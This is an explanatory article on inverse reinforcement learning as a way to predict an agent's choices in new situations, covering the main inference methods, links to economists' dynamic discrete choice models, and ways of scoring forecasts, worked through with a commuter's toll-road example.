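# Predicting what an agent will do in new situations from the goals its behaviour reveals

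## Predicting behaviour from inferred goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, make a series of choices, then looks for a reward function that would explain them. This function represents what the agent pursues by assigning a number to each situation or action. The observer can then use it to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. For example, a driver's past routes may reveal how much extra time the driver accepts to avoid a toll, which helps predict which road the driver will take after a bridge closes. Anyone can later check that prediction, unlike a claim about the driver's inner motives.

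Economists have done very similar work since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use much the same mathematics but have different priorities. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond when a government changes a tax or a rule, while many of the people who built IRL had only a side interest in prediction, because IRL researchers mostly want to train machines from expert demonstrations.

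### Rewards, policies and dynamics

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), dynamics T(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less than early ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the description of a state must include everything relevant to the decision.

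A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. To find the best policy, one scores each action by what it pays now plus what it makes possible later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′ and the sum runs over all next states.

An agent that plans perfectly takes the action with the highest Q-value, which depends on both the reward and the dynamics. Behaviour alone therefore does not show whether the agent chose an action because the action itself is rewarding or because of where it leads.

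Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this problem for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms. Two of them assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed paths. Ng and Russell also found that, for any given policy, many reward functions make it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes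 every action equally good. To choose among these rewards, they preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which they admitted was a heuristic.

### Three uses of an inferred reward

People want inferred rewards for different purposes, and a method can serve one of them well and another badly.

Much of the work in this field aims to get a machine to do the task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known application, in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter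 to perform advanced manoeuvres. The helicopter has to fly well, but it hardly matters whether it banks exactly when that pilot would have.

A second purpose is to learn what someone values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls this preference elicitation and contrasts it with imitation, where the inferred preferences need not match the expert's real intentions as long as they help the learner. An economist who wants to know whether a new tax leaves people better off needs the inferred reward to measure their welfare, and a reward can predict behaviour well without doing so.

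The remaining purpose is to predict the agent. Arora and Doshi's running example is a car that has to merge into a congested freeway and must predict what the car already in the lane will do. Their other predictive applications include taxi routes, pedestrian movements, and an observer trying to slip past a perimeter patrol. That observer needs to know where the guards will be, not how to patrol well or what the guards value.

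A forecaster can know an agent's goals and still predict its behaviour wrongly. If the agent considers two routes equally good, a machine that only has to do the task may take either, but a forecaster who names the wrong one has made an error. A forecaster can also predict correctly while being wrong about what the agent values. Suppose a cyclist avoids a street because of a dog, and an observer who has never noticed the dog thinks the potholes are the reason. The observer's forecasts will still be right as long as the dog and the potholes stay on the same street.

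### How a forecast works

Forecasting behaviour from an inferred reward takes three steps. First, the observer records what the agent does, as sequences of states and actions. Second, the observer infers a reward under which those actions make sense. This requires the dynamics the agent faced and a planner model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into actions. In the simplest planner model, the agent always takes the best action. Most current methods instead use a soft planner, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but not certain. Third, the observer describes the new situation as an MDP and plans again with the inferred reward, which produces a policy that serves as the forecast.

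Rawat and Rust write the policy as a function f of the discount factor, the reward and the dynamics. Given an observed policy and known dynamics, we infer the reward by inverting f. We then predict behaviour in a new situation by applying f to the same reward and the dynamics of that situation.

Suppose a commuter can take a highway to work in 20 minutes for 2 euros in tolls, or a free road in 35 minutes, and takes the highway every morning. Suppose also that the commuter cares only about minutes and euros, knows both figures for each road, and always picks the option with the lower total cost. If a minute is worth v euros to the commuter, the highway costs 20v + 2 and the free road costs 35v. The choice of the highway implies that 20v + 2 is less than 35v, so v must be above 2/15, or about 0.13 euros.

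The observer learns only that inequality. A hundred more mornings on the highway would add nothing, because under these assumptions each one gives the same information as the first.

Now the highway closes and a tunnel opens, with a travel time of 22 minutes. The tunnel saves 13 minutes compared with the free road, so the commuter will pay a toll of t euros if v exceeds t/13. At a toll of 1 euro, v only has to exceed 0.08. The observer knows that v is above 0.13, and can therefore be certain that the commuter will take the tunnel without knowing v exactly. At a toll of 6 euros, v would have to exceed 0.46, and the observer can't tell whether it does. A commuter with v at 0.30 would take the free road and one with v at 0.60 would take the tunnel, yet both would have driven the old highway every day. The observer can predict the choice only for tolls up to about 1.73 euros, which is 13 times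 2/15. To predict it at higher tolls, the observer would need to have seen a choice that reveals more about v. If the commuter had once paid 10 euros to save 15 minutes, v would be above 0.67 and the commuter would certainly take the tunnel even at 6 euros. If the commuter had refused to pay 5 euros for the same saving, v would be below 0.33 and the commuter would certainly take the free road at a 6-euro toll.

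The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If an employer pays the tolls, the highway habit reveals nothing about v. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) works through a fuller example, in which a parent drops a child at school before going to work and buys groceries on the way home. It lists six possible reasons for this parent to avoid a toll road: sensitivity to the price, the school's deadline, lack of a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, and congestion caused by other drivers. A sufficiently flexible reward function can incorporate the effects of all six, and will then look like a preference.

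### Why a reward might carry over where a copy does not

Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative to IRL, copies the behaviour directly. It treats predicting actions from states as an ordinary prediction problem, without inferring a reward or assuming that the agent's actions are good. For the commuter, it learns a single rule, which is to take the highway at the fork. Once the highway closes, this rule can't predict the commuter's route at any toll, because it gives the free road a probability of zero and doesn't include the tunnel.

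Russell argued that a reward should transfer to new situations better than a policy. In Arora and Doshi's account of the argument, even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the results of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward stays the same, and if the environment gains new states, the observer only has to extend the reward to them. As the formula for Q shows, a policy depends on both the agent's goals and the dynamics under which the observer watched it, and IRL tries to separate the two. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a cloned policy as tied to its training dynamics, but calls a reward transferable "in principle". In an illustration from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning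 with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy moved unchanged into a new environment could produce "quite meaningless behaviors" even when the starting point stayed the same.

Cloning can work better than it did in the example of the commuter's fork. If the record had covered many mornings with many different tolls, a purely statistical model could have learned how the commuter responds to price. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economists' reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences and can predict the effect of a policy that has varied enough in the past. Tran and colleagues think cloning, restricted to the roads actually available, may be enough to predict a driver's next turn in a stable network. But one wrong step can take the forecast into a state the record doesn't cover, where further errors become more likely.

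The case for inferring rewards was also developed for the first use, doing the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that an expert's best policy may not be best for a robot with a different body or different capabilities, so the robot does better to learn the expert's goal. A forecaster has to predict the same agent in a changed world, and the argument applies there only if the agent itself will plan again. A commuter who weighs the tunnel against the free road will behave as the inferred reward implies. Another commuter might follow a colleague's car for a month out of habit, which even a carefully inferred reward would not predict.

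Replanning is not enough if the inferred reward is wrong. Tran and colleagues hold that transfer succeeds only where the reward captures a stable preference rather than the peculiarities of one city or set of sensors. Rawat and Rust warn that a misidentified reward can fail in new environments much as a behavioural clone does.

### Five kinds of unobserved situation

"New situation" covers quite different things. The table sorts them by the part of the MDP that differs from what the observer has watched.

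| Kind | What differs | For the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Unvisited states or new starting points | Only where the agent finds itself | Setting out from a friend's house |
| New destinations | Where the journey ends; the costs of travel stay the same | A new job across town |
| Added or removed options | The actions available in some states | The highway closes and the tunnel opens |
| Changed payoffs | What a familiar action pays or costs | The toll on the highway doubles |
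| Changed dynamics | Where a familiar action leads, and how often | The tunnel jams on half of all mornings |

Predictions for unvisited states depend a good deal on how the observer represents the reward. If the reward is a separate number for each state, a state the agent has never entered has no number, or an arbitrary one. Observers usually avoid this problem by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where each φ is a measurable feature and each w is a weight to infer. The commuter's features are minutes and euros, with weights of −v and −1. Any road with a known length and toll then has a reward, even if nobody has seen the commuter use it. To predict routes to a new destination, the observer keeps the same weights and changes only the endpoint.

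Features also make it possible to forecast behaviour when a payoff changes, since a higher toll changes the euros but not the weights. Economic forecasts often take this form. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past data contain almost no examples of how Danes behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the car market would look under a range of other taxes.

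Tran and colleagues argue that a closed road should be removed from the list of available actions rather than penalised in the reward. Even with a large penalty, a planner can still choose the impossible route, and it will do so if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

Separating goals from circumstances matters most when the dynamics change. Suppose the tunnel keeps its 1-euro toll, at which the forecast was certain, but a jam now adds 20 minutes on half of all mornings. If the commuter knows the odds and cares only about the average, the expected time rises to 32 minutes and the saving over the free road shrinks to 3. The toll is now worthwhile only if the commuter values a minute at 0.33 euros or more, and the highway record is no longer enough to predict the choice. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic. If the inference fails to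 separate drivers' preferences from the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in town but fail in the countryside.

Real events seldom fit one row of the table. When the highway closes, many of its other users will switch to the free road, which then takes longer than 35 minutes. The commuter loses one route, and the other becomes slower. Tran and colleagues therefore ask anyone forecasting the effect of a toll or closure to keep recomputing everyone's choices together until they are consistent with the travel times they produce. In their review of transport research, they found less evidence on responses to actual interventions of this sort than on planning across large networks.

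## How a reward is inferred and turned into a forecast

Many commuters take the toll highway one day and the free road the next, even though nothing has changed. If a commuter always picks the road with the better trade-off between time and toll, no fixed value of a minute explains both choices. The main inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods differ mostly in how they handle such inconsistency, so they produce different kinds of forecast. Some give only totals or a single best path, while others give a probability for every path the agent might take.

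### Matching the agent's totals

The method of Abbeel and Ng, known as feature matching, compares behaviour by its totals. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, then every policy π has a list of expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of a policy π is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same totals μ(π) earn the same reward whatever the weights w are. An observer who finds a policy with the agent's totals can therefore match the agent's performance without knowing w.

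The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It searches for the weights under which the agent's totals score higher than those of every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below a small tolerance. The output is the collection of policies, from which a designer can pick one by inspection. Alternatively, a program can draw one at random at the start of each run and follow it to the end, with the odds set so that the average totals match the agent's.

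Matching totals leaves much of what a forecaster needs to know undetermined. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the two drove for two minutes in a "nasty" style, trying to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy was in collision 13% of the time, close to the driver's 12%, but it spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47%. The policy is good enough to imitate a nasty driver, but much less adequate for predicting which lane other cars should avoid.

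*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a more extreme case, in which a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Feature matching would allow a model to match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges.

### A best path without probabilities

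*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) aimed to reproduce the behaviour itself. Each training example is a map with a start, a goal, a path that a person chose, and measured features at every location. The method searches for feature weights under which the person's path scores higher than every alternative. The required lead grows with the difference between the paths, which can be measured by counting the places on the alternative that the person didn't visit. There may be no weights that meet all these requirements, so the method allows violations but penalises them.

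Checking every alternative path would take too long, so the algorithm checks only the one that scores highest after it adds a bonus for every place the person avoided. It finds this path by running an ordinary route planner on the map with the bonuses included. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the person's path and away from those of the planner's path, and repeats the process.

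The weights also apply to new maps and goals. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on a satellite image with a single example path. When the example followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a different region, and when the example stayed under trees, the planner did the same there. They also trained a classifier to predict the next step directly. It got 70 to 85% of individual steps right, but the full paths it produced were poor, which fits the earlier point that errors build on one another.

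The forecast is the path with the highest total reward on the new map. The method gives no probabilities, so it can't represent a driver who takes the second-best road one day in five. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) add in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method has trouble when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, either because people are imperfect or the map omits something they care about.

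### Averaging over possible rewards

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. They assumed that the agent usually, but not always, takes the best action:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b available in s.

Q\* is the value of an action if the agent behaves perfectly from then on. A soft planner is more likely to choose actions with higher Q\*, and α expresses how reliably it does so. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify 1/α with temperature in physics. When the temperature is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the agent acts almost at random.

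The observer begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any observation. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no expectations, and one that favours reward functions with a few high values and many low ones when the agent is heading for a goal. The observer multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability of each observed action under that function, then rescales the results to get the posterior. An occasional visit to the free road now makes some rewards less probable but no longer rules any out.

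The posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves at random between neighbouring reward functions, accepting or rejecting each move so that in the long run it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It keeps track of the best policy for the current reward and revises it only when a new reward makes some other action better, which avoids planning from scratch at every step.

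To make a forecast, the observer computes the probability of each action under every sampled reward and averages the results. This differs from planning once with the average reward. Suppose a commuter makes no mistakes, and the record leaves 0.30 and 0.60 euros as equally likely values of a minute. The 6-euro tunnel is worthwhile only above 0.46 euros a minute. The average value is 0.45, so planning with the average reward predicts the free road with certainty, and that prediction has an even chance of being wrong. Averaging the two forecasts gives the tunnel a probability of 50%. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the average reward is the right policy for somebody who has to do the task rather than predict it, because it minimises the expected loss of value.

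The obstacle to Bayesian IRL is computation. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) noted that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later introduced a sampler that also handles continuous states and scales better than PolicyWalk.

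### A probability for every path

Ziebart and colleagues went back to feature matching and asked which of the many matching distributions over paths to choose. Their answer was the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. The strange driver who does a whole month's interstate miles in one trip drops out, because that distribution is very uneven. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution that remains has a simple form:

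P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) lists the path's feature counts, such as its minutes and euros, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward get equal probability, and every extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

The observer still has to find the weights. Ziebart and colleagues choose those that make the observed paths as probable as possible. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to the weights turns out to be a plain difference:

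gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts the model expects

If the model predicts more left turns than the drivers make, the algorithm lowers the reward for left turns. It stops when the predicted and actual counts match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a second-best answer. Matching the counts also provides Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee.

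Computing the expected counts is the hard part because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by making two passes over the network. For a driver with a known destination, the passes work as follows.

The backward pass starts at the destination, with Z = 1 there and Z = 0 everywhere else. It then moves outwards, repeating two calculations for every other state:

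Z(s, a) = exp(R(s, a)) × Z(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), summed over the actions available in s

After enough repetitions, Z(s) is the total weight of all paths from s to the destination, up to some maximum length. The probability of turning onto a road is that road's share of the total, Z(s, a) / Z(s).

The forward pass starts with a probability of one at the origin and moves it through the network, dividing it at each junction according to the turn probabilities. Adding up the probability that arrives at each road over all time steps gives the expected number of visits to that road. Multiplying those visits by the road's features gives the expected feature counts used in the gradient.

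The observer uses the same two passes to forecast. If the driver has a new destination, the backward pass starts from there instead. If a road is closed, the observer deletes it and runs both passes again. The output includes the probability that the driver will use each street, which a single best path can't provide.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* explains why this needs less data than learning turns directly. A driver's next turn depends on conditions along the whole route ahead, so a model that learns turns needs data on many combinations of destination and traffic. In the reward model, congestion on one road changes only that road's reward, and the passes calculate how this affects the choice of turn at every earlier junction. However, Ziebart and colleagues also gave each road segment its own weight to capture whatever their measured features had missed, and these weights help only on roads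 that drivers in the data have used.

### The commuter with noisy choices

A soft planner can forecast the choice that remained uncertain when the commuter always took the highway. Suppose the highway still takes 20 minutes and the free road 35, but the commuter now takes the highway on 88% of days when the toll is 2 euros and on 73% when it is 4 euros.

With two options, the soft planner makes the log-odds of choosing one equal to its lead in reward. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. For 88% against 12% they come to about 2, and for 73% against 27% to about 1. Let a minute cost m and a euro cost c, both in units of reward. The highway saves 15 minutes, so:

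15m − 2c = 2

15m − 4c = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2c = 1, so c is 0.5 per euro. Then 15m = 3, so m is 0.2 per minute. The commuter values a minute at 0.2/0.5, or 0.40 euros.

The tunnel saves 13 minutes over the free road and costs 6 euros. Its reward advantage is 13 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.5 = −0.4, and log-odds of −0.4 correspond to a probability of about 40% of taking the tunnel. At a 1-euro toll, the advantage is 2.1 and the forecast is 89%. The soft planner thus gives a usable forecast at both tolls, whereas the perfect planner gave certainty at 1 euro and no answer at 6.

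Following the gradient would have led to the same weights. With 100 days at each toll and starting penalties of 0.2 per minute and zero per euro, the model predicts that the commuter takes the highway on 95% of days at either toll and spends about 570 euros in total. The commuter paid 468, so the algorithm raises the penalty per euro and keeps adjusting both weights until the predicted minutes and euros match the record.

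The inconsistency is evidence here, because the observer can use the rate at which the preference weakens as the toll rises to infer the value of a minute, not just a lower limit. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the recorded percentages. If the observer had counted 70% at the 4-euro toll instead of 73%, the forecast for the tunnel would fall from 40% to 33%. The forecast also assumes that a straight line fitted to tolls of 2 and 4 euros continues to 6 euros.

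The forecast also assumes, less obviously, that the commuter's choices will be as noisy at the tunnel as on the daily drive. The two weights describe both what the commuter wants and how consistently the commuter acts on it. Doubling them leaves the value of a minute at 0.40 euros but makes the choices more consistent, which lowers the tunnel forecast to 31%. This could happen without any change in goals if the commuter thinks harder about an unfamiliar tunnel than about the daily drive.

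### Three equal paths

The soft planner of Ramachandran and Amir and the path distribution of Ziebart and colleagues give the same probabilities for a single choice between two roads, apart from the scale that α sets. They can differ when the agent makes several choices in sequence. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One road out of A leads directly to B (route 3), and the other forks into routes 1 and 2.

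Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. Two routes pass through the fork and only route 3 avoids it, so the backward pass has the driver head for the fork with probability 2/3 and then take each branch with probability 1/2.

Ramachandran and Amir's rule divides probability action by action. At A, the best route through the fork is as good as route 3, so each road gets 50%. Routes 1 and 2 then split the fork's 50%, getting 25% each. On the way back from B, the percentages can change because the roads divide in different places. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of data. At worst, the best route may not be the most probable one, because it passes many junctions. On held-out taxi trips, Ziebart and colleagues' path distribution also predicted somewhat better than the action-by-action rule.

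Equal shares aren't always the better forecast, though. Suppose the city digs a second tunnel beside the first, with the same 6-euro toll and the same travel time. The path distribution treats it as a new route and raises the total probability of using a tunnel from 40% to 57%, although the commuter has gained nothing. If the commuter first decides whether to pay for a tunnel and only then picks one, the action-by-action rule keeps the total at 40%, which seems much more plausible. Which forecast is better depends on whether the commuter sees the routes as real alternatives or as versions of the same one, and a map doesn't show that.

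### When outcomes are random

The path formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues at first used an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. This gives lucky outcomes too much weight.

In the jammed tunnel example, the toll is 1 euro, and the trip takes 22 minutes on half of all mornings and 42 on the others. With weights of 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per euro, the average tunnel trip is worth −6.9 and the free road −7, so the commuter should be nearly indifferent. The approximation instead adds up the exponentials of the trips' values, and the 22-minute trips make up most of the tunnel's sum. It therefore gives the tunnel a probability of 81%, as if the commuter could partly choose to have no jam.

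Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. They maximise only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time of each choice. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) puts it, the change removes the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment itself. The resulting planner, here with a discount factor, has three lines:

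Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line is the ordinary planning equation, which averages over chance outcomes before comparing actions. The second line replaces the highest Q with a soft maximum, which is slightly larger when several actions are good. Using the ordinary maximum instead gives the standard algorithm for perfect planning. For the jammed tunnel, the new planner gives a probability of 52%.

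Gleave and Toyer describe this agent as maximising its reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions, which lets the observer treat poor actions as random mistakes. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the model is identical to the 2008 one when outcomes are certain, as they are for a driver on an ordinary road map. The causal version is still used. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

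Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the maximum causal entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss when the observer knows the dynamics and the agent's true feature totals. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what actually happens, and the worst case is taken over all behaviour that fits those dynamics and totals. This is a good reason to use the method when little else is known. But the guarantee applies only to the situation the observer has recorded. It doesn't cover a commuter whose highway has closed, where the forecast depends on the reward still applying. It also doesn't provide a way to choose among rewards that fit the record equally well.

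### Inferring the destination

So far the observer has known where the driver is going. If not, a partly completed trip provides evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination d, given the path driven so far from A to B, is proportional to:

P(path so far | d) × P(d)

P(d) is the prior, perhaps the share of past trips that ended at d. To obtain the first factor, take all the complete paths from A to d and find the share of their total weight that belongs to paths beginning with the stretch already driven. Each of those consists of that stretch followed by some path from B to d, so:

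P(path so far | d) = exp(R(path so far)) × Z(B to d) / Z(A to d)

The reward of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels, and the probability of destination d is proportional to Z(B to d) / Z(A to d) × P(d). The backward pass computes both Z values. Their ratio is high if reaching B has brought the driver closer to d, and low if B is a detour.

Suppose that on Saturdays the commuter drives to a gym four times out of five and otherwise to the office. The only road to the office crosses a bridge and takes 30 minutes. The gym is 15 minutes away directly, or 30 minutes by way of the bridge. The observer sees the car cross the bridge. Every trip to the office does so, but few trips to the gym do. If each extra minute lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.2, someone going to the gym takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. By Bayes'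 rule, the probability that the commuter is going to the office is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.047), or about 84%, even though most Saturday trips are to the gym.

When two destinations lie in the same direction, an observer can't tell from the path which one the agent is heading for and has to rely on the prior. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, a westbound trip in Pittsburgh all but rules out three destinations in the east. The probability is then split between two in the west, mostly according to how often drivers go to each. The observer can still forecast the next turn by averaging the turn probabilities over the remaining destinations.

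### The same model in economics

Economists reached the same soft planner by a different argument. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent plans perfectly, but every action also carries a random "shock", an extra gain or loss that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. For example, the commuter may want to stop at a bakery on the free road one morning. If the shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, averaging over them gives exactly the soft planner's exponential choice probabilities. Economists call this the logit version of the model.

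In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved that John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from the 1980s, follows the same gradient as maximum causal entropy IRL and assumes the same policy when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Rust's algorithm solves the planning problem for a trial set of weights, checks how probable the observed choices are, and adjusts the weights. Given the commuter's record, an economist using Rust's algorithm and a computer scientist using maximum causal entropy IRL would both forecast 40% for the 6-euro tunnel.

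The noise in the commuter's choices might come from mistakes or from reasons the observer can't see. If it comes from mistakes, a commuter who values a minute at 0.40 euros is right to refuse the tunnel at 6 euros and wrong to take it. If it comes from unseen reasons, the commuter is right every day. Both explanations give the same forecast but different estimates of how much the tunnel benefits the commuter.

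The economists' work also offers a way to reduce computation. Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL must both solve the whole planning problem again after every change to the weights. Sanghvi and colleagues show that a 1993 method by Hotz and Miller avoids this by estimating from the record how often the agent makes each choice, then using those frequencies to estimate the future reward that follows each choice. This helps only with inferring the reward. Once the highway closes, the old frequencies describe choices the commuter can no longer make, so the observer has to solve the new planning problem in full.

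## How a forecast is scored against what the agent does

Suppose the tunnel opens with a 6-euro toll and the commuter takes it on 40 of the first 100 mornings. The soft planner forecast 40%, so it deserves a good score. How a different forecast should score depends on what the observer measures, and it can get full marks on one measure and fail completely on another. Some scores compare the predicted actions with the recorded ones. Others measure how much reward the forecast policy would earn, or how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

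### Comparing the forecast with recorded actions

The simplest score is the share of states in which the agent takes the forecast's most probable action. Arora and Doshi describe a version that counts the recorded state-action pairs the forecast policy reproduces. This kind of score counts every mistake equally and does not reflect how much probability the forecast gave its top action.

Observers often score a predicted journey by path overlap, the share of the agent's route, by distance, that the predicted route also covers. Ziebart and colleagues reported this share for taxi trips, along with the percentage of trips on which at least 90% of the distance matched. Path overlap gives partial credit, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one of two 10-kilometre routes still scores 80% if the routes share 8 kilometres. That suits a planner estimating how busy each road will be, but not someone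 waiting for the driver on the 2 kilometres the forecast missed.

Unlike those two scores, log-likelihood uses the forecast's probabilities. The observer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecast gave to each action in the held-out data, which is behaviour kept back from fitting. Averaging over actions and reversing the sign gives the log loss, where lower is better. The probability of a whole path also includes the chance events along it, but Sanghvi and colleagues point out that these don't depend on the reward, so they cancel when the observer compares inferred rewards. Ratia and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum over all states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, so a wrong prediction in a state the agent never enters doesn't affect the score.

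Even a perfect forecast has some log loss if the agent's choices vary. The average splits into two parts:

log loss = randomness of the agent's own choices + D(agent ‖ forecast)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a given state it is the sum, over actions, of π(a) log(π(a)/π̂(a)), where π is the agent's policy and π̂ the forecast. It is zero only when the two agree, and swapping π and π̂ generally changes the result. An observer of a real agent doesn't know π exactly and so can't compute the divergence. But the agent's randomness adds the same amount to every forecast's log loss, so the difference in log loss between two forecasts equals the difference in their divergence.

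Doubling the commuter's weights lowers the tunnel forecast to 31%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 2%. If the commuter takes the tunnel on 40 mornings in 100, the three forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast for the tunnel | Mornings predicted correctly | Log loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (original weights) | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 31% (doubled) | 60 of 100 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
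| 2% (ten times larger) | 60 of 100 | 1.62 | 0.95 |

All three forecasts give the free road the higher probability, so they have the same share of correct predictions. Log loss distinguishes them, and it also shows there was little to gain over giving each road 50%, which would have scored 0.69.

### Comparing values and rewards

The value gap, which Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error, is the difference between what the agent's own policy and the policy derived from the inferred reward would each earn under the agent's true reward. They prefer it to counting matched actions because a single different action may decide whether the task succeeds. It is the right measure for a machine that has to do the task.

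We can also compare the inferred reward with the true one directly, without comparing policies, but a useful distance between them has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC*. A reward and a large multiple of it are far apart by subtraction but rank all policies identically, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

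Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by putting each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The extra terms remove potential shaping, a change to the reward that cancels out along every path. The observer then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

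The reason to measure rewards this way is that behaviour in one environment can hide a mistake in the inferred reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks A above C and C above B. As long as A is available, the policy goes to A and passes every behavioural test. If A becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, which the user likes least. A forecaster who tests only in situations where the agent has already been observed could miss this kind of mistake.

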